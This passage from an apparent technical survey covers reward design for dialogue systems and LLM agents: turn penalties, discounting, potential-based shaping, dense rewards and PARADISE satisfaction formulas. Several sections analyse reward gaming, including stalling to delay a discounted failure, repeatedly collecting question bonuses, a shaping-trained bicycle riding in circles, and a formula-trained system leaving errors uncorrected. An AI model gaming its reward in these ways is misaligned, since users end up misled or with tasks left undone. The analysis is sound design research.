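GP-MBCM's behaviour largely fits the objection, since it ended dialogues after three turns and usually failed. But it earned the lowest return of the four systems under the reward it was trained on, so the penalty did not make short failures optimal. The other two systems trained with that reward took longer than the human operators, who averaged 7.37 turns. All three failed to find policies that would have scored higher under their reward, while the fourth system found such policies with more frequent feedback.

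### Stalling

Discounting creates the opposite problem if failure carries a negative reward, because a later failure counts for less. At γ = 0.95, a penalty of 1 shrinks to 0.77 after five turns and 0.36 after twenty. A system that is likely to fail can therefore improve its return by delaying the failure, perhaps by asking the caller to repeat herself or offering to search again.

A turn penalty can cancel this incentive if it is large enough. If failure costs F points and a turn costs c, stalling for one turn saves (1 − γ)F and costs c, so it pays when

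(1 − γ)F > c

With a failure penalty of 60 and a turn penalty of 1, stalling increases the return at γ = 0.95, because delaying failure by one turn reduces the discounted failure penalty by 3 points. At γ = 0.99 the reduction is only 0.6 points, which is less than the turn penalty, so stalling doesn't help. A designer who combines a turn penalty with discounting can make this comparison before training.

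The hang-up interpretation explains where the incentive comes from. In the discounted formula, a caller who hangs up brings a reward of 0, while a caller who stays until the system fails brings −60. The system therefore gains if it exhausts her patience first. A company would presumably count both calls as failures. If the designer does too, the expected return becomes

−F + γⁿ × p × (S + F)

where S is the reward for success. Delay now never helps. Designers can get the same effect simply by setting failure to 0 and moving the whole gap into the success reward, for example by using 180 and 0 instead of 120 and −60. Under a turn penalty alone, those two versions lead to the same decisions, whereas under discounting only the version with failure at 0 removes the reason to stall.

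### Choosing the size of the penalty

Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the usual reward of 20 for success and −1 per turn suits different tasks. They used simulated users in six domains, including restaurants, hotels, televisions and laptops. In each domain, they trained one policy on 3,000 dialogues, drawing the weights on success and length at random for each dialogue and giving them to the policy as an input. This let them see how the policy behaved at nine balances of the two weights. Training a separate policy for each balance would have taken 9,000 dialogues per domain. For each domain, they then picked a balance by hand, near the point where more weight on success stopped raising the success rate, and trained new policies with it.

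With the turn penalty fixed at 1, the chosen success reward ranged from 14 for restaurants in Cambridge, where users search by three criteria, to 47 for laptops, where they search by eleven. The success rate for laptops rose from 44.6% to 54.6%, and the average dialogue grew from 7.5 turns to 8.7. In the four domains in between, success rose by about 3 to 5 points with little or no change in length. For Cambridge restaurants, the lower reward cut success from 88.8% to 86.2%, and Ultes and colleagues concede that their selection method failed there.

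A higher reward for success justifies longer dialogues, but that does not explain the whole improvement. Under the original reward, the old laptop policy has a return of 20 × 0.446 − 7.5 = 1.4, and the new one has 2.2. By the same measure, the new policy does at least as well as the old one in all five domains where the researchers raised the success reward. Training with a reward of 20 had evidently not found the best policy for that reward, and widening the gap between the rewards for success and failure made good policies easier to find.

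Ultes and colleagues note that a system trained with too much weight on success becomes insensitive to irritating actions, such as asking the user to repeat something, provided the dialogue succeeds in the end. With too little weight on success, the system may offer unsuitable results before it has found out what the user needs.

Rewards set by intuition also make a system hard to correct. Paek points out that if a client dislikes an action, the developer may have to change the rewards, the state description or γ to remove it, with little idea of what else will change. Paek thought many developers would be better off writing rules they understand. The search by Ultes and colleagues gives the numbers some empirical basis, though people still chose the final balance and no real users took part.

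Different users may also need different penalties. In another of Paek's examples, an airline's system starts by keeping the call short, but it becomes clear that the caller is exploring holiday prices and doesn't plan to buy a ticket yet. For this caller, the system should penalise turns less and perhaps even reward a longer conversation, as designers of chit-chat systems often do. The designer could make the reward depend on the type of user, which enlarges the state the system has to learn from, or train a separate policy for each type and switch between them as the system becomes more confident about the caller's type. Either way, the system has to distinguish callers who are browsing from those who are stuck, since both produce long calls.

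### Turns, tokens, seconds or effort

A dialogue system can lower its turn count without saving the user any work, for example by putting five questions into one turn or by listing every restaurant in the centre instead of asking about cuisine. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports behaviour like the second example in a system that ran on GPT-4o-mini with instructions and no further training. This system's dialogues were much shorter than those of the other systems tested, but its replies were longer and often contained complete descriptions of places that matched the request only loosely. It completed 32.3% of tasks, compared with 54.4% for the basic version of the paper's own system. It had not been trained with a turn penalty, so the result shows only that a low turn count can go with more reading and low task completion.

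Designers can add a penalty for the text a user has to read. In *Dialogue Management for Interactive API Search*, Eberhart and McMillan (2021) built a system that helps programmers find the right function in a software library. The system lost 1 point per turn, plus 0.3 for showing an unrequested list of results and 0.5 for showing an unrequested full page of documentation. Showing the page unasked therefore loses an extra 0.5 points, while making the user ask for it loses 1 point for the extra turn, so the system should show the page whenever it expects a request with a probability above 50%. In simulated searches of one library, the trained system recommended a function together with its full documentation 969 times. The researchers' hand-written rules would have done the same in only 30 of those situations. The two policies earned almost the same average reward, so the simulation gives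 little reason to prefer either approach.

Language models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a token count captures long replies as well as long dialogues. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model to help users write documents, write code and solve mathematics problems. Their reward adds a score for the finished work to

−min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

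where the tokens are those that the user reads and writes, λ sets the price of a token, and an LLM judge rates how interactive the conversation was on a scale from 0 to 1. The cap keeps the length charge from outweighing everything else, but once a conversation reaches it, further tokens are free.

In simulated mathematics conversations, training reduced the model's average token use from 3,400 to 2,370 and raised its accuracy from 11.0% to 16.5%. In a study with 201 people, users of the trained model finished their documents in 10.4% less time than users of the original model and were 17.6% more satisfied. However, the reward also included document quality and interactivity, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the token penalty. Each participant also had to complete at least eight turns, which limited how far the model could shorten the conversation.

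Wu and colleagues measured time but did not train on it. Seconds are probably closer to what users care about than tokens, especially on the telephone, where a list that takes moments to skim on a screen can take half a minute to hear. But a simulated user answers at computer speed, so to train on time, the designer would have to estimate how fast people read, think and type.

Measuring time also doesn't distinguish easy questions from hard ones. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) penalised the agent for the effort its questions required of the user. A question is low-effort if the user already has the answer in mind, medium-effort if the user has to admit to not knowing, and high-effort if the user has to find out, for instance by reading code. The agent loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one, and gains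 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort. Training then clips the total reward to the range from 0 to 1. If success counts as 1 and we ignore the small bonuses, a high-effort question halves the reward for success and takes nothing from a failure, so it is worth asking only if it at least doubles the chance of success. In this respect, the effort penalty works more like a discount factor than a turn penalty.

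On 488 tasks that involved finding the relevant part of a program, 75.6% of the trained agent's sessions were low-effort, compared with 37.8% for a version trained without the effort term. Including the term did not lower the task score, which was 56.3 with it and 53.4 without it. Asking no questions did not guarantee a low-effort session, because a session also counted as high-effort if the agent gave a wrong answer to a vague request without asking anything.

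### What tires users

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, compared a penalty on the agent's questions with human judgements. Each question adds 1 to the penalty, plus up to 1 if it is hard to read and up to 1 if it was avoidable, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer. An LLM judge assigns both additions. Two annotators read pairs of customer-service and research conversations and decided which conversation in each pair would be more tiring.

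In 60 pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, the annotators agreed with the full cost in 75.0% of judgements, leaving out ties, and with the avoidability score alone in 73.6%. The number of words in the questions matched their judgements 56.7% of the time, little better than chance. In another 60 pairs, where the number of questions differed, the annotators found the conversation with more questions more tiring overall in only 62.5% of judgements. This is evidence for penalising questions according to whether they were necessary, although the annotators only read the conversations and did not have to answer the questions.

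Zhang and colleagues also measured how much task reward was lost when questions were limited, using eight models and four customer-service domains. They did not train the models, so the results show how much the questions contributed to task reward, but not what a model would learn from a penalty on asking them.

| Limit on questions | Reduction in attention cost | Loss of task reward | Share of the benefit of asking that remains |
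|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

Without a limit, the agents averaged 49.4 points out of 100. Questions beyond the third added about 1.8 points of task reward per unit of user attention, roughly half the average of 3.5. A designer who values a user's attention at more than about two points per unit should therefore set a limit. The old scheme, which gives 20 for success and subtracts 1 per turn, is equivalent to subtracting five points per turn on the 100-point scale, though one question can take up to three units of attention.

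The best limit also depends on how well the agent asks questions. In the telecom domain, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When Zhang and colleagues valued attention at three points per unit, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. On a shopping task, agents with no limit uncovered only 31.1% of the requirements the simulated shopper was holding back. These agents were already failing to ask questions they needed to ask, and a length penalty would discourage them from asking more.

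### How current training treats length

Much language model training in 2025 and 2026 uses no discounting. *EPO* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and sets γ to 1. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) trains models for social conversation by computing one result at the end and applying it equally to every turn and token.

Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, trace this to the learning method. Group relative policy optimisation, which compares several attempts at the same task, usually treats a whole conversation as a single action. This leaves no later steps to discount, so γ is in effect 1 and the incentive to finish quickly disappears. They demonstrated the difference by having a small model guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. With a method that allows discounting, lower values of γ led to fewer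 turns, and the model approached binary search, which halves the range every time and needs about 5.6 turns by their calculation. They add that others who use the group method adjust the maximum number of turns instead. A turn limit is a crude substitute, because it does not penalise any turn before the limit and rules out every turn after it.

Designers can build the discount into the reward itself, so a system with a reported γ of 1 may still reward speed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, let a model retry mathematics problems after wrong answers. Their training algorithm uses γ = 1.0, but a correct answer at turn t earns a reward of γᵗ, where this second γ is below 1. CollabLLM has no discount factor in its reward formula but penalises token use.

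Other researchers keep an ordinary discount factor. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) models customer conversations with γ below 1 and an outcome such as a purchase or a resolved issue. Feng and colleagues combine a reward for success and efficiency with a per-turn discount factor.

Adding a turn penalty to the group method has a side effect, because the method divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at a task succeed, four in five turns and four in seven, and the penalty is 0.01 per turn. The rewards are 0.95 and 0.93, and after the division the scores are +1 and −1. Four successes and four failures would get the same scores without a penalty. So when all the attempts have the same outcome, even a tiny penalty can push the model towards shorter conversations as strongly as a difference between success and failure would push it towards success. If all eight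 fail, the penalty pushes the model towards shorter failures, and Peng and colleagues' problem returns. Multiplying the success reward by γᵗ avoids this problem, because every failure has a reward of 0 regardless of its length.

### Unrealistically short training dialogues

Conversations can also become too short without a turn penalty. Cho, Jeong and Park (2026), in *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale*, generated conversations for training agents. Their first pipeline gave a strong model a task and kept the conversations that met a checklist for success. The model often finished complex tasks in a single turn, with none of the clarifications and follow-up requests that real customers make. The researchers called this an "efficiency trap" and then added a simulated user who asks for only one or two parts of the task at a time and reacts to each reply. The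 average conversation grew from 12.84 turns to 21.79.

Most of that growth came from an increase in the average number of tasks per conversation, from 1.63 to 2.48. The number of turns per task rose only from about 7.9 to 8.8. Still, the reason for the short conversations matters when setting a length penalty. If a simulated user states the whole request at once, further questions look like a waste of turns, and a system trained with that user would learn not to ask them.

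Zhang and colleagues similarly found that results depended on the simulated user. They limited GPT-6 Astra to one question and had it review each question before sending it. The review raised task reward by 11.7 points with simulated users who disclosed only what the agent asked for, and lowered it by 2.5 points with users who followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Nobody yet knows which kind of simulated user is more realistic.

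## Rewards for individual turns

Turn penalties and completion rewards don't distinguish useful turns from useless ones. Suppose a system handles a twenty-turn booking call correctly, except that it records Thursday instead of Friday in the third turn. The call fails, but the total reward doesn't show which turn caused the failure. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Training can identify which action caused a failure by averaging over many calls, because recording the wrong day almost always leads to failure, while the other nineteen actions also occur in calls that succeed. Longer calls require more of this data. Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the problem, that language model agents often take between 10 and more than 100 turns per task. Group relative policy optimisation scores each attempt as a whole, so in a failed attempt,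 a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

Designers can instead reward useful turns directly. Rewards given at many turns are called dense, as opposed to sparse rewards, which come only at the end of the conversation. A system can learn faster from dense rewards, but the designer has to decide in advance which turns are useful.

### Bonuses that a system can collect repeatedly

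Suppose a designer keeps the usual 20 points for success and −1 per turn, and adds 2 points whenever the system asks for a slot. In the five-turn restaurant call, the system asks for three slots by name, so its return rises from 15 to 21. But a system that asks for the area at every turn and never books anything gains a net 1 point per turn, so after 22 turns it has earned more than the system that books the table.

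A bonus of 0.5 removes the incentive to keep asking forever, but it still changes the best policy, though less visibly. Each question now lowers the total reward by half a point instead of a whole one, so an extra question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points instead of 5.

Another fix is to reward the system only once for each slot. Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, gave their system a positive reward for a turn that requested a new slot, offered a suitable venue or answered all the user's questions, and a negative reward for any other turn. When they trained the system and the simulated user together, this raised the share of dialogues with a suitable venue from 82.8% to 86.5%, and the success rate from 71.6% to 73.0%, compared with a reward for success at the end plus a small turn penalty. When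 they trained only the system, the success rate was about the same under both rewards. Rewarding each slot once stops the repetition, but it still rewards the system for asking about things the caller doesn't care about.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses a potential φ(s), a number for each state that estimates how promising it is. The system then receives an extra reward at every turn:

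F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where s is the state before the turn and s′ the state after it. The system gains when it moves to a more promising state and loses when it moves back. In the restaurant call, φ could be the number of slots filled, with φ set to 0 once the call ends. With γ = 1, this gives:

| Action | φ before | φ after | F | Original reward | Reward with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask an open question | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
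| ask for party size and time | 2 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| ask for area | 4 | 5 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| read the details back | 5 | 5 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| book the table and report it | 5 | 0 | −5 | 19 | 14 |

The return is 15 with or without F, but with F the system earns something immediately for useful questions. It earns nothing for asking for the area again, because the slot is already full. If the system clears the slot and fills it again, it loses a point and then regains it.

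The same cancellation happens in any call. Over N turns, the extra rewards add up to

Σ γᵗ[γφ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)] = γᴺφ(s_N) − φ(s₀)

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final potential φ(s_N) is 0, the sum is −φ(s₀), which depends only on how the call starts. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

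Individual rewards can look wrong even when the total is right. With γ = 0.9, the system loses half a point for reading the details back, since F = 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. This looks like a penalty for checking, but the system would not avoid the loss by skipping that turn, because the final loss of 5 points would then come one turn earlier and count for half a point more.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. In slides on their paper, Klassen (2016) describes a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because it earned a bonus for moving towards its goal and lost nothing for moving away.

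Although the extra rewards cancel out, they can help by giving the system a first guess about which states are good. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learning system with shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose table starts from the potentials. A poor guess slows learning, but enough experience corrects it. In practice, training may stop before that point, which can leave the system with a worse policy.

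### The end of the call

The guarantee depends on the final potential being 0. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. If these potentials are not set to 0, the system prefers the ending with no reward for any γ above about 0.1.

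Something similar could happen on the booking line. Suppose a caller only wants the restaurant's phone number, which the system can give in one turn for a return of 19. If the final potential were the number of slots filled, the system could first spend three turns collecting all five booking details and earn 20 − 4 + 5 = 21. With a final potential of 0, the detour earns only 16. The same rule applies to calls that end at a turn limit.

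The end of the call is also where a turn penalty differs from shaping. Suppose γ is 0.95 and φ is 20 in every state until the call ends. On every turn except the last, F = 0.95 × 20 − 20 = −1, the same as a turn penalty of 1. On the last turn, φ drops to 0 and F is −20. This larger deduction cancels the advantage of a short call, so calls of any length lose 20 points in discounted total. An ordinary turn penalty subtracts only 1 point on the last turn, so short calls keep their advantage and the best policy changes.

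Shaping also has no effect if training gives each conversation a single score instead of crediting turns separately. In the basic group method, all attempts at a task start from the same state, so the extra rewards add the same constant to each attempt's return. Subtracting the group average removes that constant.

### Learning the shaping term

A count of filled slots omits a lot of information, such as whether the system recognized them correctly. In *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) instead learned the potential from data, using a recurrent neural network, which processes a dialogue turn by turn and carries information forward. At each turn, the network received 147 numbers describing the system's beliefs, the latest actions and the turn number, and it produced one number.

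The researchers trained the network on up to 18,000 simulated dialogues whose returns under the usual reward they knew. They minimised

(R − Σ rₜ)²

where R is the return of the dialogue and rₜ is the network's output at turn t. The outputs therefore had to add up to the return, but nothing specified how to divide it between turns. Su and colleagues then used each output as the potential at that turn, on the hypothesis that it would be informative.

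They tested the shaping network on a system that recommends restaurants in Cambridge. With simulated users, the system learned faster over the first 1,000 dialogues than it did without shaping or with an earlier hand-written shaping method that required the user's goal as input. They then trained systems from scratch on 400 dialogues with paid human users, averaging results over three policies for each method. Shaping again helped early in training, when a system learning from real people annoys them most. The network didn't require these users' goals as input, though it had been trained on simulated users whose goals were known.

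### Learning a reward from ranked dialogues

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, replaced the original reward with a learned one. They automatically scored several dialogues for task completion and similarity to human replies. They then trained a reward model to score each turn, so that the turn totals ranked the dialogues in the same order as the automatic scores.

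One of their two methods, RewardMLE, treats the ranking as a series of choices. The model picks the best dialogue from the whole set, then the best of the rest, and so on, with probabilities that depend on the totals. If three dialogues have totals of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the correct order is

e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49

Training adjusts the turn rewards to raise this probability. The other method, RewardNet, also uses the sizes of the scores. If three dialogues score 100, 60 and 40, it adjusts the turn rewards so that the dialogues' totals match shares of 50%, 30% and 20%.

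The researchers tested both on MultiWOZ 2.0, a collection of human conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar services. The combined score is the average of two completion rates plus a score for similarity to human replies.

| Method | Dialogues ranked at a time | Success | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinTL, imitation only | none | 74.9% | 97.8 |
| CASPI, an earlier learned reward | 2 | 82.8% | 104.8 |
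| RewardNet | 3 | 84.3% | 106.3 |
| RewardMLE | 5 | 83.4% | 106.4 |

Most of the improvement came with the earlier learned reward, and ranking more dialogues at once added about 1.5 points. With only a tenth of the training dialogues, RewardNet reached 79.0% success, more than MinTL achieved with all of them. The researchers had also used the combined score to rank the training dialogues, so these results partly measure how well the model learned its own target. In a separate check, ten people rated replies at 50 turns and preferred the new method to the two strongest earlier ones.

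The ranking constrains only each dialogue's total reward, so many ways of dividing that total among the turns fit it equally well. A model could put the entire reward on the last turn and still rank every dialogue correctly. The division matters because Feng and colleagues set γ to 0 to keep training stable, so each reply received only its own turn's reward and no credit for its effect on later turns.

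### When per-turn rewards made an agent worse

*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment on airline customer service. The researchers trained agents on tasks from τ-bench and tested them four times on each of 50 tasks from τ²-bench. Every training task came with a list of correct tool calls, so a program could compare each turn with the list. The researchers chose the first set of rewards in the table below by intuition.

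| Kind of turn | First reward | Frequency in successes minus failures | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| call identical to a listed one | 1.0 | +67.1 points | 1.0 |
| call partly matching a listed one | 0.5 to 0.99 | +8.4 | 0.5 or more |
| lookup that changes nothing | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0 |
| unlisted change to the database | 0.1 | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| call that causes an error | −0.1 | −76.0 | −0.1 |

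The larger of two models solved 58% of test tasks before training, 68% after training with a sparse reward, and 54% after training with these dense rewards. The drop of 14 percentage points in the paper's summary is the difference between the last two figures. The smaller model started at 63.8% and ended at 64.6% with the sparse reward and 57.3% with the dense ones.

Modecrua and colleagues examined 5,952 training conversations to find out why. The learning method, a variant of group relative policy optimisation, gives each turn one score for its own reward and another for the outcome, then adds them. Lookups scored +0.05 on average for their own reward, but the outcome score lowered their total to −0.65. Training therefore discouraged lookups that the designers meant to encourage, even though an agent can't change a reservation it hasn't found. The researchers call this advantage misalignment.

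They also found that the dense rewards spread the learning signal too widely. Under the sparse reward, 86.4% of the signal went to turns that fully or partly matched listed calls. Under the dense rewards, this share fell to 47.5%, and 26.5% went to lookups and unlisted changes.

However, the paper attributes only 5% of the 14-point gap to misalignment and 25% to the diluted signal, which would make the rewards responsible for about 4 points. It attributes the other 70% to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model and was three times higher in the sparse run. This split is uncertain because no two runs in the paper differ only in whether they used the sparse reward or the first dense one.

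### Iterative Reward Calibration

The paper's remedy is to set the rewards from data:

1. Run the current agent on the training tasks and record which conversations succeed.
2. Classify every turn by comparing its tool call with the correct ones.
3. For each kind of turn, calculate the correlation between its presence in a conversation and success.
4. Set its reward in proportion to that correlation, or to 0 if the correlation is weak.
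5. Calculate the scores that training would actually use, and check that each kind of turn is encouraged or discouraged as intended.
6. Repeat until no mismatches remain and the rewards correlate well enough with success. Two or three rounds were usually sufficient.

The researchers also reduced the weight of the separate outcome score to 0.3 and discounted the outcome by a factor of 0.9 for each turn before the end, which removed the remaining mismatches in their analysis. The revised rewards follow the formula only loosely. Errors have by far the strongest link with failure, yet they receive the same reward as unlisted changes, whose link is weak.

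With calibration, the larger model reached 69.5% and the smaller one 66.7%, which is 1.5 and 2.1 points higher than with the sparse reward. A difference between two versions tested on 200 conversations each has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so both gains could easily be due to chance. In one closely matched pair of runs on the smaller model, with the same learning rate and number of steps, the calibrated reward scored 62.0% and the sparse one 64.6%. The experiment is reasonable evidence that calibration avoids the damage caused by the first dense rewards, but it doesn't establish that calibrated rewards are better than a sparse one.

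Correlation also doesn't reliably show what a turn contributes. Lookups have almost no correlation with success because successful and failed conversations both contain them. An apology might correlate with failure because agents apologise after mistakes, and a penalty would then teach the agent to stop apologising. Step 5 would not catch this, since it only checks that training carries out the designer's intention. The method also needs a list of correct calls, which a company rarely has for a real customer.

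### Dense or sparse?

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, separated the effect of how detailed the reward is from the effect of which turns receive it, which the airline experiment had mixed together. They trained each version of an agent for a single update on the same batch of retail conversations from τ²-bench. The score in the table is the average share of required database changes that the agent made correctly on new tasks.

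| Reward | Turns credited | Score |
|---|---|---|
| no training | none | 52.2% |
| success or failure | all | 48.4% |
| share of correct changes | all, equally | 56.3% |
| share of correct changes | those where the database improved | 51.0% |
| share of correct changes | random | 51.3% |

The more detailed reward helped, but only when every turn received credit. Concentrating the credit on turns that made visible progress did no better than concentrating it on random turns. This is probably because a successful exchange takes five to eight tool calls, most of them lookups, while in 98% of conversations the database improves at only one turn. Crediting only that turn teaches the agent nothing about the steps that led to it. On a second benchmark with a different model, concentrating the credit lowered success by 4.8 points over 32 repetitions.

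A single update is weak evidence about long training, and the drop under the success-or-failure reward may not last. Modecrua and colleagues' larger model gained 10 points from a sparse reward in 60 steps. Still, Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that partial credit at the end provides much of the benefit of a dense reward, and the designer doesn't have to judge individual turns. Three levels of credit (0, 0.5 and 1) worked almost as well as the continuous score.

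More detailed rewards can also have drawbacks. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained travel-planning agents with end-of-task rewards of varying detail. Their largest model succeeded 62.8% of the time with the most detailed reward and 60.9% with a yes-or-no reward. But its accuracy on unrelated question-answering tasks, which was 41.9% before reinforcement learning, fell to 36.7% with the most detailed reward and 38.7% with the yes-or-no reward. In *RSPO* (2026), an agent for a simulated web shop was trained only on a learned dense reward. Its success rate rose at first and then declined, while the dense reward kept rising.

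Dense rewards are therefore most useful early in training, when a system rarely succeeds, and riskiest later. One response is to start with a dense reward and then switch to an outcome reward. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, this worked best for the two smaller models but worst for the largest, which presumably needed less help at the start.

The system can also estimate the value of each turn itself. *VETTA* (2026) trains a second, smaller network to predict the return, V, from each point in the conversation, and credits replies according to how the prediction changes. The basic calculation is r + γV(s′) − V(s), the shaping formula with V in place of φ. The designer then only has to define the outcome, but the network learns from the same sparse results, and its predictions are least reliable at the start of training, when they would be most useful.

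## Defining and modelling user satisfaction

A reward based on task completion, whether given at the end of a call or turn by turn, does not measure what the user thought of the call. NJFun, for example, completed more tasks after training, but its survey scores did not visibly improve. Satisfaction is also harder to define than completion, because a user can be pleased with one aspect of a call and annoyed by another.

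Suppose a caller asks a dialogue system for a restaurant table for four on Friday at seven. The system is friendly throughout, but it asks her three times which part of town she wants, apologising each time. It then tells her that she has a table, but not that it has recorded the day as Thursday. When she hangs up, she is satisfied with the outcome, because she believes she got what she wanted, and with the system's manner, but not with the effort of repeating herself. She learns about the mistake when she arrives at the restaurant on Friday. A survey straight after the call would have recorded her satisfaction at that moment. Her approval on reflection, meaning her opinion once she knows the facts and has had time to consider the call, is much lower.

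Surveys can pick up some of these differences. In *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021), programmers used a virtual assistant that was secretly operated by a person. On a five-point scale, they gave it about 4 for understanding them but only about 2.8 for the pace of the conversation. But a survey cannot reveal a mistake that the user hasn't noticed. *On the Usability of Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Larsen, 2003) analysed a Danish trial of telephone banking and looked separately at 35 customers who had needed an extra call for their two assigned tasks. All 35 reported that they had completed both tasks, but only 21 had.

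### How PARADISE turns ratings into a formula

The best-known model of satisfaction is *PARADISE*, an evaluation framework that Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T published in 1997. *PARADISE* assumes that satisfaction depends on whether the task succeeded and on "dialogue costs" such as length, and uses survey ratings to estimate how much each matters.

They explain the method with invented data about two agents that give train times over the telephone. Agent A checks details explicitly, for example by asking the caller whether she wants to go from Trento to Milan. Agent B includes the detail in its next question, for example by asking what time she wants to leave Merano, and relies on her to object if the city is wrong.

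To measure success, the researchers compare four details of each call (departure city, arrival city, time of day and departure time) with the caller's assigned task. They then correct the share of matches for chance by calculating kappa:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of details that match, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. Each possible value makes up some share of the correct answers, and the sum of the squares of these shares gives an estimate of 0.079 for P(E). In 100 calls, agent A got 318 of 400 details right, so its κ is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777. Agent B got 236 right and has a κ of 0.555.

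Correcting for chance agreement makes different tasks comparable, since it is easier to guess between morning and evening than among four cities. But the correction depends on how the evaluator groups the details. Walker and colleagues note that pooling all four details makes chance agreement look smaller and κ larger. For the departure city alone, chance agreement is 0.265 and agent A's κ is 0.70.

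Costs are counts of things the designer wants to keep low. The example uses the number of utterances and the number of repair utterances, which are those that go into correcting a misunderstanding. Because κ and the counts have different scales, the researchers convert each one to a Z score, its distance from the average in standard deviations:

N(x) = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)

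They then fit a linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict the survey ratings from the Z scores. For 16 invented users, eight per agent, the result is:

Performance = 0.40 N(κ) − 0.78 N(repair utterances)

The number of utterances is left out because that number adds almost nothing to the prediction once the formula includes the number of repairs (the two counts have a correlation of 0.91).

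| Average per user | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 6) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| κ | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Repair utterances | 27.0 | 10.1 |
| Performance | −0.44 | 0.44 |

Agent A got every detail right for six of its eight users, and agent B for only four. But agent B gets the higher score, because agent A's κ is only 0.24 standard deviations above the overall average, while its repairs, which count against it, are 0.69 above and have almost twice the weight. Even in this invented sample, the difference is only a trend, with a p-value just below 0.07.

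Once the weights are known, the formula can predict satisfaction without further surveys. It can therefore serve as a reward, at least for calls where someone knows the user's goal and can calculate κ.

### What a system would learn from the formula

A system trained on this formula would learn to leave some mistakes uncorrected. The number of repair utterances has a standard deviation of about 12.3 in the sample, so each one lowers the score by 0.78 / 12.3 = 0.063. Correcting one of the four details raises κ by 0.27. Since κ has a standard deviation of about 0.35, this adds 0.40 × 0.27 / 0.35 = 0.31 to the score. The correction therefore raises the overall score only if it takes fewer than five repair utterances. In the sample dialogue with agent A, sorting out the cities takes ten. Unless the system had a quicker way to check the cities, as agent B does, it would score higher by not checking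 them and giving the caller the time of a train from the wrong city.

The formula also doesn't penalise ordinary utterances. This hardly reduces its accuracy on the original data, where long dialogues also contained many repairs. But a system trained to maximise the formula's score could produce long dialogues with few repairs, and the extra utterances would not lower its score.

Walker and colleagues invented the ratings, so these weights are not evidence of what train passengers want. A system can learn the opposite behaviour from the same kind of formula with different weights. *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2013) used simulated users to train a restaurant system on a hand-written score. The score adds 0.25 for each correct slot and subtracts 0.75 for each wrong slot, 3 for each empty slot and 0.015 for each turn. Correcting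 a wrong slot therefore raises the score by 1, which outweighs the penalty for up to 66 extra turns. With a shaped version of this reward, the system learned to confirm all three slots and took 11.6 turns per dialogue.

Walker's group also used PARADISE scores as a reward with real callers. El Asri and colleagues recount that the group trained an agent that read out email over the telephone, rewarding it at the end of each call with its predicted performance. About a hundred dialogues were enough for the agent to learn whether to keep control of the conversation or share it with the caller, but not how best to summarise messages.

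### Do the weights hold for other systems?

Larsen fitted the formula to the banking trial and compared the weights with those for four telephone systems at AT&T. For the AT&T systems, "success" is whether users said they had completed the task.

| System | Task success | Speech recognition | Other predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVID (banking) | 0.41 | 0.47 | none | 51% |
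| TOOT, version 1 (train times) | 0.45 | 0.35 | interruptions by the user, −0.42 | 47% |
| TOOT, version 2 (train times) | 0.33 | 0.45 | time, −0.14 | 55% |
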